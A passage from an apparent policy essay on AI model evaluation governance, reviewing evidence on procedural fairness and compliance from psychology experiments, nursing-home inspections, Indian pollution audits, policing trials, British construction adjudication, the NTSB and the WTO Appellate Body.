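They then gave 136 students a newspaper account of a murder trial. In some versions the defendant had bragged to friends about the crime, in others someone else had bragged about it, and in the rest the defendant's guilt was unclear. The police either behaved properly or lied to get a search warrant, and the court either convicted or acquitted the defendant.

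When readers knew whether the defendant was guilty, the match between guilt and verdict explained 41% of the variation in how fair they thought the outcome was, and the procedure explained 3%. When they did not know, the verdict made no significant difference and the procedure explained 8%, though that effect fell just short of statistical significance. Readers also criticised the procedure more when it had produced the wrong verdict, even if the police had behaved properly.

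In a second experiment, 123 students read that the defendant had died, either by execution after a trial or because a victim's father shot him on the way into court. When the defendant was clearly guilty, the students thought his death about equally fair in both versions. They preferred the trial only when they were unsure of his guilt.

These experiments could easily have missed a modest effect of procedure, because 136 people were spread over 12 versions of the story and only about 11 read each one. They also measured what onlookers thought was fair, and none of the participants had lost anything or had to comply with a decision.

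A larger problem with applying these experiments to AI is that the readers both had a moral conviction and knew the truth for certain, so we can't tell which mattered. If it was the conviction, a developer that regards a delay as a commercial nuisance may still respect a fair procedure. If it was the knowledge, a fair procedure will do little to win over any developer that is confident in its own tests, even when nothing moral is at stake. The students in Lind, Kurtz and colleagues' experiment are some evidence against the second possibility, because they knew they were innocent but still responded to the kind of trial, though the charge against them was much less serious than murder.

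Skitka and Houston also describe a national survey about Elián González, a Cuban boy whose relatives in Miami fought to keep him from returning to his father. Before federal officers seized the boy, Skitka and Mullen asked people how strongly they felt about the outcome and how fair they thought the government was being. The strength of people's convictions best predicted whether they accepted the decision afterwards. Adding their earlier opinions about the government's fairness did not significantly improve the prediction. Other researchers challenged the analysis. Skitka and Mullen defended it in *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns* (2008), but conceded that early opinions about fairness sometimes predict later ones.

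### The Swedish experiments

*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson et al., 2019) reports 28 experiments in Sweden that varied both procedure and outcome. The researchers also asked participants directly, "How willing are you to accept and comply with the decision?"

In most of the experiments, people gave their opinion on a policy, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools, and then read who had made the decision and what it was. In nine others, school classes received about $290 on average to keep for a party or give to Doctors Without Borders, and Esaiasson and colleagues varied how each class reached its decision. The table shows the effects on acceptance in three of the experiments, on a scale where 1 is the difference between complete refusal and complete acceptance.

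| Experiment | People | Effect of the procedure | Effect of getting the preferred outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travellers at a Gothenburg station: referendum instead of experts, religious symbols | 312 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| School pupils: a say before experts decide, instead of no say | 118 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Random sample of Swedish adults: referendum instead of local council, begging ban | 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

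Only the first of the three procedural effects is statistically distinguishable from zero. The second experiment is the most relevant to AI evaluation, because it gave pupils a hearing before experts ruled. The pupils thought the procedure was fairer when they had a say, but they were hardly more willing to accept the decision.

Esaiasson and colleagues describe the effect of the outcome as about twice that of the procedure, which understates the difference they found. Across the 27 main experiments, the simple average effect is 0.33 for the outcome and 0.04 for the procedure. The outcome significantly affected acceptance in all 27 experiments, and the procedure did so in seven. Some of the procedures tested, such as choosing representatives by lottery, did not strike people as fairer. But even in the 18 experiments where the favoured procedure significantly raised perceived fairness, it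 raised acceptance by only about 0.05.

People who thought the procedure was fair were much more willing to accept the decision, as earlier researchers had found. But in 25 of the 27 experiments, people were more likely to think the procedure was fair if they had won. A developer's complaints about an evaluator's methods after an adverse verdict may likewise be mainly a reaction to the verdict. An evaluator should therefore ask for the developer's written opinion of the methods before the tests begin, because that would be better evidence than later complaints.

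### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers measured. Many earlier studies measured how fair people thought the procedure was, while Esaiasson and colleagues mostly measured the effect of changing the procedure itself. Winning or losing affects how fair people think a procedure was, so an analysis that holds perceived fairness constant removes part of the outcome's influence and makes the outcome look less important. For example, *The Role of Perceived Injustice in Defendants' Evaluations of Their Courtroom Experience* found that, after accounting for perceived fairness, the results of defendants' cases explained nothing more about their attitudes to courts and judges. That does not show that defendants would have felt the same whatever the court decided.

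MacCoun describes a study of litigants in nine American states who could accept an arbitrator's award or reject it and go to trial. Their decision was more strongly associated with how fair they thought the procedure was (a standardised coefficient of 0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20). The litigants were making real decisions with money at stake, but the researchers had not assigned anyone to a fairer or less fair hearing, so the association may not be causal.

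The studies also concerned different kinds of decision. A trial or a pay dispute is about one person, who can be heard and treated with respect, whereas a national policy affects everyone, and a single voter hardly expects a personal hearing. A verdict on one company's model is more like a trial, which is a reason to expect a hearing to increase acceptance somewhat more than the Swedish results suggest. Setting a threshold for the whole industry is more like making a national policy.

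Brockner and Wiesenfeld note that earlier research had linked fair procedures more closely to people's opinion of an institution, and fair results more closely to their satisfaction with a particular decision. Esaiasson and colleagues acknowledge that fair procedures may build trust over a longer period, even if they do little to make people accept one unpopular decision. For an evaluator, that would mean the benefit of a fair hearing comes mainly in later disputes.

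The Swedish results are also compatible with Brockner and Wiesenfeld's pattern, because Esaiasson and colleagues' main analysis estimated one effect of procedure for winners and losers together. If half the participants won and the procedure made no difference to them, an average effect of 0.04 would mean an effect of about 0.09 for the losers. This is more encouraging but still only about a quarter of the effect of winning.

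A favourable verdict has a much larger effect than a fair procedure, but an evaluator could rely on it only by clearing every model. When the evaluator has to rule against a model, the procedure is one of the few things it can still improve, so a gain of 0.09 may be worth having.

Several of these findings fit Lind and Kees van den Bos's fairness heuristic theory, the idea that people use the fairness of a procedure in place of information they lack. Laboratory experiments that MacCoun reviews support the theory. Having a say mattered less when people knew how others had fared, when they learned the outcome before they learned about the procedure, or when they already knew whether they could trust the person in charge. The theory also explains why procedure mattered to Skitka and Houston's readers mainly when they were unsure who had committed the murder.

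A developer has its own test results and can often see how evaluators judged its rivals, so it needs this substitute less than a student does. But it may know very little about a new evaluator. The theory therefore predicts that fair procedure will matter most while an evaluator is new, and that developers will rely more on the evaluator's record as they learn whether it tends to be right.

### Pacifying the people who lose

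Acceptance is worth encouraging only if the decision deserves it. MacCoun warned that people's liking for fair treatment leaves them open to manipulation, because a body can offer courtesy and a hearing far more easily than a good result. He connected this to the Marxist idea of false consciousness, in which institutions keep people from seeing how badly those institutions serve them.

One of his examples is an American injury case in which the lawyers had agreed on a settlement without their clients present. The plaintiff's lawyer worried that the client would refuse it because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, led her into an empty courtroom and let her tell her story from the witness chair. She then agreed to the settlement. Her testimony did not change its terms, though she may have felt that she had received a trial.

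An AI evaluator could do something similar by listening politely to every objection and then publishing the report it had already written. The developer might accept the verdict more readily, but the test would be no better. Developers could also do this to the public, for example by holding a friendly consultation about a release date they had already fixed. Such hearings raise perceived legitimacy but not normative legitimacy.

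MacCoun suggests comparing what a procedure leads people to believe with what it does. For an evaluator, the simplest comparison would be to count how many objections it receives to draft findings and how many of them lead to changes. If none ever have, either the drafts are very good or the evaluator doesn't seriously consider objections. An independent check of a sample of the rejected objections could show the public which is true.

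The Swedish participants often judged a procedure less fair simply because they had lost, so a developer's refusal to accept a verdict is weak evidence that the evaluator had no right to issue it.

### From students to AI companies

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, and most had little to lose. None had to withhold a product worth a great deal of money. Earle and Siegrist ran survey experiments in Switzerland and the United States on whether the public should have a say in experts' decisions. They found that procedure made no difference when people considered the issue important. A release decision is important to the developer, so the developer may react more like those people than like a student discussing a work goal.

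MacCoun cites a simulation in which the procedure influenced how willing mental health professionals were to comply with malpractice verdicts, which they at least had the training to dispute on the merits. He also reports that lawyers and their clients looked for similar things in a fair arbitration hearing, but that professionals who represented taxpayers in audits paid more attention to the outcome than the taxpayers did. Companies usually deal with evaluators through professionals, who may likewise be less swayed by good treatment than the people they represent.

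Nearly all the experiments also end soon after the decision, so they cannot show whether someone who says "I accept" on a questionnaire will look for a way around the decision six months later, when a rival has released a competing model. Individual answers also don't show how a company will behave after its engineers, lawyers and executives have argued about the decision. Researchers can observe that behaviour in field studies of firms, but they have more trouble showing what caused it.

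A closer experiment would give engineers the two results from the 20% case, ask them to defend the 14%, and randomly assign them to an evaluator that answers their objections or one that ignores them. It could also vary the evaluator's past accuracy, to directly compare the effect of procedure with that of a record of correct results. But the effect of procedure may be small. If the engineers' answers had a standard deviation of 0.25 on the acceptance scale, roughly what the Swedish results imply, researchers would need about 400 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05. Far fewer people than that decide whether to release a leading AI model, so the experiment would mostly have to study their subordinates.

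## Field studies of regulated firms and their auditors

Unlike laboratory experiments on students, field studies examine managers who face real inspectors and have something to lose. They measure three things that are easily confused: whether the inspector's findings are true, whether the people inspected think the inspector was fair, and whether they change their behavior. A regulator can improve one of these without improving the others.

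### Australian nursing homes

In 1987 the Australian government took over nursing home inspections from the states and set 31 standards for matters such as health care, privacy and safety. A team of at least two people, one of them a nurse, spent an average of 6.5 hours in each home and rated every standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action. The team then discussed its ratings with the staff, and sometimes went back for more evidence when the staff disputed one. The home had six weeks to object to the final report. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar process for AI companies.

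Makkai and Braithwaite's *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (1996) used these inspections to test whether fair treatment makes organisations comply. The researchers scored each home from 0 to 31 on how far it met the standards. Inspectors returned to 341 of the original 410 homes, mostly 18 to 20 months later, so the researchers could see which homes had improved. Inspectors who independently rated the same 50 homes agreed closely, with reliabilities of 0.93 to 0.96.

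After the second inspection, the researchers asked the homes' chief executives, called directors of nursing, about five aspects of fairness:

- consistency, or whether inspectors treated different homes alike
- correctability, or how easily a home could get a complaint heard or a mistake put right
- control, or whether inspectors listened and whether what the director said affected the ratings
- impartiality, or the absence of bias over race, sex, age and the like
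- ethicality, or respect for the director's rights

They measured a sixth aspect, accuracy, by asking each director after the first inspection how many of the 31 ratings they agreed with. Directors agreed with 28.5 ratings on average, and 42% agreed with all 31.

The combined score for the first five aspects did not significantly predict whether a home improved. Moving from the bottom of the fairness scale to the top was associated with an estimated improvement of 1.5 standards, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 2.4 to a gain of about 5.4, so the study can't rule out a useful effect. When the researchers examined the aspects separately, only control significantly predicted improvement.

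Fairness was much more closely related to directors' satisfaction with the inspection programme. Satisfaction had a correlation of 0.54 with the combined fairness score, compared with 0.15 with the home's second inspection result and 0.01 with its first. Its correlation with agreement with the ratings was also weak (0.08). An evaluator could easily mistake directors' satisfaction for compliance.

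The result for control is encouraging for anyone who wants AI evaluators to hear developers out, but it has other possible explanations. Directors who argued well may have talked inspectors into better ratings without improving the home. Makkai and Braithwaite reply that, in that case, inspectors would not have agreed with one another so closely. The timing is a bigger problem. Directors answered the questions about control after the second inspection, so those whose homes had just done well may have remembered the inspectors as better listeners. Six independent tests also have about a one in four chance of producing at least one significant result by luck, although the researchers had expected control to matter most.

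Inspectors' behaviour seems to have mattered too. Homes improved more when their inspectors reported using a lot of praise, and one standard deviation more praise was associated with about 1.5 more standards met. *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (Braithwaite, 1994) reports that, in the same programme, compliance improved after visits from teams that believed in expressing disapproval without treating the home as an outcast, and fell after visits from teams with a more stigmatising attitude. Nobody assigned inspectors to homes by their manner, so these are associations as well.

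Fear of punishment predicted improvement no better than overall fairness did. In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai found partial support for the idea that nursing homes comply when they expect inspectors to detect violations, but no support for the idea that the certainty or severity of sanctions affects compliance. This is some evidence against treating every organisation like the calculating developer in the repeated game, though the range of sanctions was narrow.

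Homes hardly ever appealed. An inspector from New Jersey told the researchers that American homes rarely challenge a ban on new admissions because the ban ends as soon as the home fixes the problem, which is quicker than appealing. An AI developer might similarly be more willing to accept a verdict that lets it release the model after adding certain safeguards than one that blocks release whatever it changes.

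A manager who complies may still resent the verdict and shift the loss onto someone else. The head of an American nursing home association said that an administrator who thinks a fine is unfair will recover the money by "cutting the meat and eggs expenditure". This is one lobbyist's opinion, but an AI company could similarly comply with a verdict by holding back a model, then cut its safety budget to cover the lost sales.

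Since the directors agreed with nearly all their ratings, the study is only a weak test of how organisations respond to verdicts they dispute.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who takes measurements in three seasons and reports to the state regulator. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), when doing the work properly at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

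Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Of 473 plants, most of them textile factories, 233 entered the new system at random and 240 stayed in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
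- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took readings at a sample of plants in the old system, without warning the auditors that they might. The table gives approximate shares of readings within the legal limit, calculated from the published estimates.

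| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old one, at least a third of the readings that auditors passed were over the limit when the engineers checked them. For airborne particles, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Auditors seem to have chosen numbers that would not attract attention.

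Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. The same firms' readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than plants in the old one, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. But the share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which fits the way the regulator punished violations. It ordered or threatened closure, or cut off utilities, in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the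 limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system also make the average effect look larger. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The experiment could not separate the effects of the new system's four parts. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the money mattered, but all the plants in the new system got that change at the same time. The experiment lasted only two years, and the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors if it had run longer.

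### When the audited party chooses the auditor

In Gujarat, changing how auditors got their work and pay changed what they reported. Certification, term limits and the threat of losing a licence had not prevented the earlier arrangements from influencing their reports. A disagreement between a developer and an evaluator about a model may therefore stem from the evaluator's contract rather than the model.

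There is weaker evidence of the same problem among credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

Auditors who depended on the plants were too lenient, so a developer that chose and paid its evaluator can hardly blame the arrangement for an adverse verdict. Outsiders, though, have good reason to doubt a favourable one. An evaluator whose funders want it to look tough could instead be too harsh. Having other people repeat a random sample of the evaluator's tests would help to expose either bias, provided that they do not share it.

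Before the experiment, the plants, the auditors and the regulator all agreed that the old system produced unreliable information. Duflo and colleagues did not report whether managers in the new system thought their auditors were fair or believed the new readings. The experiment is therefore good evidence that truthful findings can change conduct, but we can't learn from it how a company behaves when it believes an honest finding is wrong.

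### Does fair treatment cause compliance?

Most of the debate over cause and effect has been about the police. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tom Tyler argued that people are more likely to obey the law when they see legal authorities as legitimate, and he treats fair procedure as the main source of that legitimacy. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020), an update of their 2017 essay, Nagin and Telep conclude that researchers have still not shown that fair procedure increases legitimacy and, through it, obedience. People who feel fairly treated do report obeying the law more, but other factors could explain the correlation.

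Nix (2021), in *Procedural Justice in Policing*, explains two of them. A third factor may produce both attitudes, as when people with strong ties to conventional society obey the law and also think well of the police. Causation may also run the other way. In one experiment, officers who read about a disrespectful and noncompliant citizen were less likely to say it was important to treat that person fairly. Both explanations could apply to the nursing homes, since a well-run home may improve and also get on with its inspectors, while an obstructive director may provoke a curt inspection.

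Tyler replied in 2017 that experiments and other causal studies, including some from outside policing, were strong enough to justify reform. The critics understood him to agree that direct evidence from criminal justice was scarce, which left the two sides arguing mainly about what to tell policymakers.

Beyond the lack of experiments, Nagin and Telep argue that people form their opinions of the police over a lifetime, from family, community and history, so a few polite encounters may not change much. They also doubt that fair treatment will reduce theft or violence, because the laws against those acts already have enduring legitimacy. Neither point carries over easily to AI. Developers have known their evaluators for a few years at most, and a 20% threshold has no such long-standing legitimacy. Fair treatment may therefore have more room to influence developers than potential offenders,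 though this is a guess.

Newer trials have had mixed results. Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) report a randomised trial at high-crime locations in several American cities in *Reforming the Police Through Procedural Justice Training*. Officers given intensive training in fair procedure behaved more fairly and made many fewer arrests, and crime fell by 14% relative to the comparison areas. However, residents did not rate the police as significantly fairer or more legitimate, although fewer thought that officers harassed people. The trial supports fair treatment but fits poorly with Tyler's explanation, because crime fell without a detectable change in the beliefs that he argues change people's conduct.

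An earlier trial in Queensland, Australia, found the opposite combination. Researchers randomly assigned traffic checkpoints to ordinary policing or to a version that emphasised fair procedure, then surveyed the drivers. According to Nix, fair treatment led drivers to see the police as much more legitimate, which made them more willing to cooperate. But it is much easier to say you would report a crime than to give up something valuable because the police told you to.

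Both trials involved police officers and members of the public. In *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior*, Rorie, Simpson and colleagues asked professionals how they would act in varied business scenarios. Fairness and legitimacy mattered only when managers had direct contact with regulators. If the same is true of AI companies, an evaluator that deals only with a developer's testing staff may have little influence on the executives who decide on a release.

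### From factories and nursing homes to AI models

Pollution is easier to re-measure than an AI model's abilities. The Gujarat auditors and engineers used the same methods to measure the same pollutants at the same point in the plant, so a large and regular gap between their readings was a sign of false reporting. In the 20% case, two honest testers got 26 and 14 from the same model. A scheme that paid AI evaluators for matching a second tester would partly be paying them to copy that tester's habits, unless someone had first specified how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities.

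Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative from the economist David Rahman, in which whoever hires the monitor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. This would be awkward to arrange at a textile factory, but a regulator could give an evaluator a model with a hidden ability the regulator already knows about, and pay the evaluator for finding it.

Nursing care is closer to AI evaluation in one respect, because standards such as privacy and dignity need judgement. The inspectors' close agreement shows that ratings on such standards need not be arbitrary. Two AI evaluators could check their consistency by testing the same model separately. Agreement would not prove them right, however, since both might do too little to draw out the model's capabilities.

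AI developers also have much more control over what outsiders see. Even in Gujarat, auditors made appointments, so a plant could run its pollution controls just for that day. The engineers avoided this by arriving unannounced, but an AI evaluator can't do that unless it has a standing right to test the model.

Truthful reports also mattered in Gujarat because the regulator sometimes acted on evidence of pollution. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the plants had their utilities cut off at least once. Most AI evaluators aren't backed by an authority that can impose such penalties, so paying them from a pooled fund, as some proposals would, might make their findings more honest, but developers could still ignore them.

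Random assignment would also be harder for AI. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, whose auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, while an AI evaluator may need months to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when learning about a client takes a lot of time or money. An evaluator that stays longer also has more time to become friendly with the developer, so it is more important that someone else recheck its work.

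## The record of older bodies that rule on disputed facts

Businesses and governments have been subject to outsiders' rulings for much longer than AI developers have, and some of the bodies that issue them have decades of results to examine. Kalkar and colleagues draw ideas for designing IVOs from finance, education, public health and science. Construction, transport accidents, trade and social media offer closer parallels to a disputed AI verdict, because the losing side often knows the subject well and still insists it was right.

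### Construction adjudication in Britain

In the 1990s, a British subcontractor with an unpaid bill could wait years for a ruling, because some contracts did not let arbitration begin until the main building works were complete. A 1996 Act gave either side of a construction contract the right to take a dispute to an adjudicator at any time. If the two sides can't agree on an adjudicator, a professional body picks one. The adjudicator has 28 days to decide, which the side that brought the dispute can extend to 42. Any longer extension needs both sides' consent.

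The loser of an adjudication must comply straight away. It may then take the dispute to a court or an arbitrator, who decides it afresh. A contractor cannot avoid adjudication by leaving it out of its contracts, because the law then supplies standard terms that provide for it.

The first judgment on the Act, the Technology and Construction Court's *Macob Civil Engineering Ltd v. Morrison Construction Ltd* (1999), concerned a company that refused to comply with an adjudicator's decision. The adjudicator had ordered Morrison, the contractor on a retail development in Wales, to pay its subcontractor Macob about £302,000. He could not work out what payment dates the two companies had agreed, so he applied the default dates in the rules, under which Morrison had given notice too late that it would withhold the money. Morrison argued that the decision was invalid because he had not let it comment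 first, and that companies had to obey only valid decisions.

Mr Justice Dyson rejected the argument because it would let any losing company allege unfairness or bias and keep the money until somebody had ruled on the allegation. He held that a decision is still a decision even if the adjudicator erred on the facts, the law or the procedure. He also held that Morrison could not treat the ruling as a decision when it wanted to challenge it in arbitration and as void when it had to pay. Dyson acknowledged that many people would call the timetable unreasonably tight and likely to cause injustice, but he thought Parliament must have known this when it passed the Act. Courts are now less forgiving about procedure and will refuse to enforce a decision if the adjudicator's conduct was seriously unfair.

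In *Bouygues (UK) Ltd v Dahl-Jensen (UK) Ltd* (2000), the England and Wales Court of Appeal held that an adjudicator's decision still bound the loser despite an obvious arithmetic mistake. Bouygues, a main contractor, had already paid its subcontractor Dahl-Jensen about £6.77 million. The adjudicator put the total due, after damages on both sides, at about £6.98 million, and ordered Bouygues to pay the difference of £208,000. But he had overlooked a contract term that let Bouygues hold back 5% of the price until later. By Bouygues's calculation, Dahl-Jensen owed it £141,000. The adjudicator refused to change his figures.

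Both companies accepted in court that he had made a mistake. The judges still held that his decision was binding, because he had "answered the right question in the wrong way". His decision would have been void if he had answered a question nobody had asked him. The judges compared that error to an accountant being asked to value one parcel of shares and valuing a different one.

The Court of Appeal was stricter with the loser, at least until a final hearing, than Raz, who thought that a clear mistake might free the loser from the verdict. Under the court's rule, a verdict would still bind the developer if the evaluator wrote 36 where its own records showed 26, and the developer could correct it only on appeal. The verdict would be void if the evaluator had tested last year's model instead of the current one.

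Bouygues did not have to pay immediately, however, because Dahl-Jensen was in liquidation. Normally a loser that pays and then wins the later case gets its money back. Here the money would have gone into a fund for all of Dahl-Jensen's creditors, and Bouygues, which had claims against Dahl-Jensen, would have recovered only a fraction of what it was owed. Insolvency law avoids this by setting the two sides' claims against each other, so that only the balance is payable. The court therefore left the judgment against Bouygues in place but suspended its enforcement. The judges raised the point themselves because Bouygues's lawyers had missed it.

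Complying first and arguing later is fair to the party that lost the first ruling only if winning later can undo most of its loss. That is easier when the loss is money than when it is a delay to an AI model. A developer that holds a model back for six months and then wins in court cannot recover that time, and its rivals may have overtaken the model. But a release can be even harder to undo, especially if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. That is a reason to hold the model back while the dispute continues. Because the developer cannot recover the lost time, a fast final hearing matters more for a developer than for a builder.

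### How often construction companies comply

*2024 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom* (Nazzini and Godhe, 2024) reports that 2,264 disputes went to adjudication in the year to April 2024, the most on record. In its survey of 166 people who work on such cases, 52% had seen no adjudicated dispute go on to court or arbitration in the past year, and another 18% said that fewer than 5% did. Only 16% said that a typical case finished within the 28-day limit, while 48% said it took 29 to 42 days and 32% said 43 to 75.

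Companies that refuse to pay usually lose again. Nazzini and Godhe found 219 reported judgments since October 2011 on whether to enforce an adjudicator's decision. The court enforced the decision in full in 77% of them and refused completely in 20%. Losers succeeded in 32 cases by showing that the adjudicator had no power to decide the dispute, and in 20 by showing that the procedure was unfair. (Some cases involved both.)

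The compliance rate is probably higher than 77%, because companies that pay voluntarily never appear in those judgments. Many enforcement claims also end without a reported judgment. Vernon and Benz (2026), in *Technology and Construction Court Annual Report 2024-2025 Takeaways*, put the court's settlement rate at around 85%. Their firm, Beale & Co, notes that the London court sent 56 enforcement claims to regional courts in a single year. But a settlement may not mean full compliance, since the winner may have accepted less than the adjudicator awarded.

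It is also unclear why so few losers reopen the dispute. Some may decide that the adjudicator was right. Others may find it too expensive to continue, since the most common claims are for £125,000 to £500,000 and a full trial could cost much of that. The reason makes little difference to the winner, but anyone copying the system for AI should expect more appeals, because a delayed model may be worth far more than a lawsuit costs.

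### The US National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent. The board cannot order a manufacturer to change a product, so strictly speaking it issues findings and advice rather than verdicts.

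The NTSB depends on the companies it investigates for some of its expertise. An aircraft manufacturer can join an investigation as a "party" and send engineers to help establish what happened, but it can't send lawyers or insurers. Each party may then file its own proposed findings, including what it thinks caused the accident. The NTSB's staff do the analysis without the parties, and the board's members vote on the final report. A party that still disagrees can petition the NTSB to reconsider, if it has new evidence or can show that the findings are wrong.

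This arrangement lets investigators use what the manufacturer knows without letting it help decide the conclusion. It also gives the manufacturer a role it can lose. In 2018 Tesla published information about a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system while the NTSB was still investigating. The NTSB removed Tesla as a party and continued the investigation without it, though Tesla said it had withdrawn.

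Federal law bars people who sue for damages from using the NTSB's accident reports as evidence, although they can use its investigators' factual reports. A manufacturer can therefore act on the NTSB's conclusions with less fear that a court will treat them as proof of fault. AI developers have no such protection when an outside evaluator publishes a damaging report, which gives them one more reason to dispute it.

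The Secretary of Transportation must reply to an NTSB recommendation within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. Private companies have no such legal duty. In 2017 the NTSB sent recommendations about driver-assistance systems to six carmakers, and by early 2020 Tesla was the only one that had not replied.

The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists 113 recommendations that the agency closed that year because it was satisfied with the response, and 12 that it closed despite being dissatisfied. Its web page *Safety Recommendations* gives 67 and 9 for the same year. On either count, the NTSB was satisfied with the response to about nine in ten of the recommendations it closed. But a recommendation can stay open for years while the recipient resists it, and the federal transport agencies have many open recommendations of this kind.

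| Recipient | Closed in 2025, acceptable | Closed in 2025, unacceptable | Still open at year's end, unacceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| All federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard | 36 | 7 | 197 |

The 197 open cases built up over many years, so they can't be converted into a yearly refusal rate, but they do show that the figure of nine in ten is too high. According to a journalism centre's count in *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026), the railroad agency had acted on only five of 81 recommendations.

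The duty to reply at least lets anyone read both sides' reasons when they disagree. The NTSB wanted the aviation agency to define "aerial work" in its regulations, because operators might otherwise use an exception for such flights to avoid stricter rules. The agency replied that it was safer for the agency to interpret the term, since it could then cover a wide variety of activities, and that its data supported this approach. The NTSB still disagreed, but closed the recommendation because the agency had made clear that it would not act.

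Recommendations seem more likely to be adopted when they take little work to carry out. After a seaplane crash in 2022 killed all ten people on board, investigators found that a small lock ring was missing from the plane's controls. The manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, changed its maintenance manual to require a new ring after every repair and warned operators about unapproved seals. By contrast, the NTSB made 50 recommendations after an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. Six months later, its chair wrote in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (2026) that the country was "no closer" to addressing many of the safety gaps. The Secretary of Transportation had acted immediately on some earlier urgent recommendations about the same airspace, so the amount of work is unlikely to be the whole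 explanation.

### The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body

When one country accuses another of breaking the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), a panel hears the case first. Until 2019 either side could then appeal to the Appellate Body, where three of the seven members heard each case. All the WTO's member countries had to agree on each appointment to the body. A country that lost had to change the offending measure, and if it did not, the winner could ask for permission to retaliate with trade restrictions.

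The United States helped create this system but came to think that the Appellate Body was exceeding its powers. The US Trade Representative's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) complained that the body missed its 90-day deadline, let members finish cases after their terms had ended, gave opinions on issues it did not need to decide, and treated its own past rulings as binding precedent. The report also objected to rulings on the substance of trade law, including a line of cases against an American method of calculating how cheaply foreign companies were selling their goods.

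Of the United States' complaints about the WTO's Appellate Body, the one about facts is the most relevant to AI. The WTO's rules limit appeals to "issues of law". The Appellate Body accepted this in principle, but held that whether a panel had assessed the facts objectively was a question of law. The USTR's *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of the WTO Dispute Settlement Body* (2018) argues in reply that the rules say only that a panel "should" assess the facts objectively, and that the drafters used "shall" 259 times and "should" 21 times. It adds that the Appellate Body at first required an error serious enough to cast doubt on the panel's good faith, but later accepted much less serious errors.

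They also argued that reviewing facts on appeal made the first hearing worse. Countries see a draft of the panel's report and can correct it. A country that expects a second chance to argue the facts may save its corrections for the appeal, so the panel never hears them. An AI developer could do the same with the errors it finds in an evaluator's draft. One remedy would be to limit its appeals to points it had already raised or could not have known about.

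The text of the rules favours the American position, but a ban on reviewing facts would leave no remedy when a panel ignored half the evidence. It is also hard to know how much the procedure mattered to the United States, because a country that dislikes the results has reason to look for faults in the process, and in the same report the United States complained both about missed deadlines and, at length, about losing.

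The United States began blocking appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, so nobody replaced members whose terms ended. By 11 December 2019 the body no longer had the three members it needed to hear an appeal. According to the European Union's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026*, the WTO has not guaranteed a binding two-stage process since that day. Howse notes in *Unappealable but not Unappealing* that the Biden administration did not reverse the policy of blocking appointments.

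In November 2026, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body. The United States refused again (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026) and said it had identified 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019. Members are discussing reforms, including making panel reports final.

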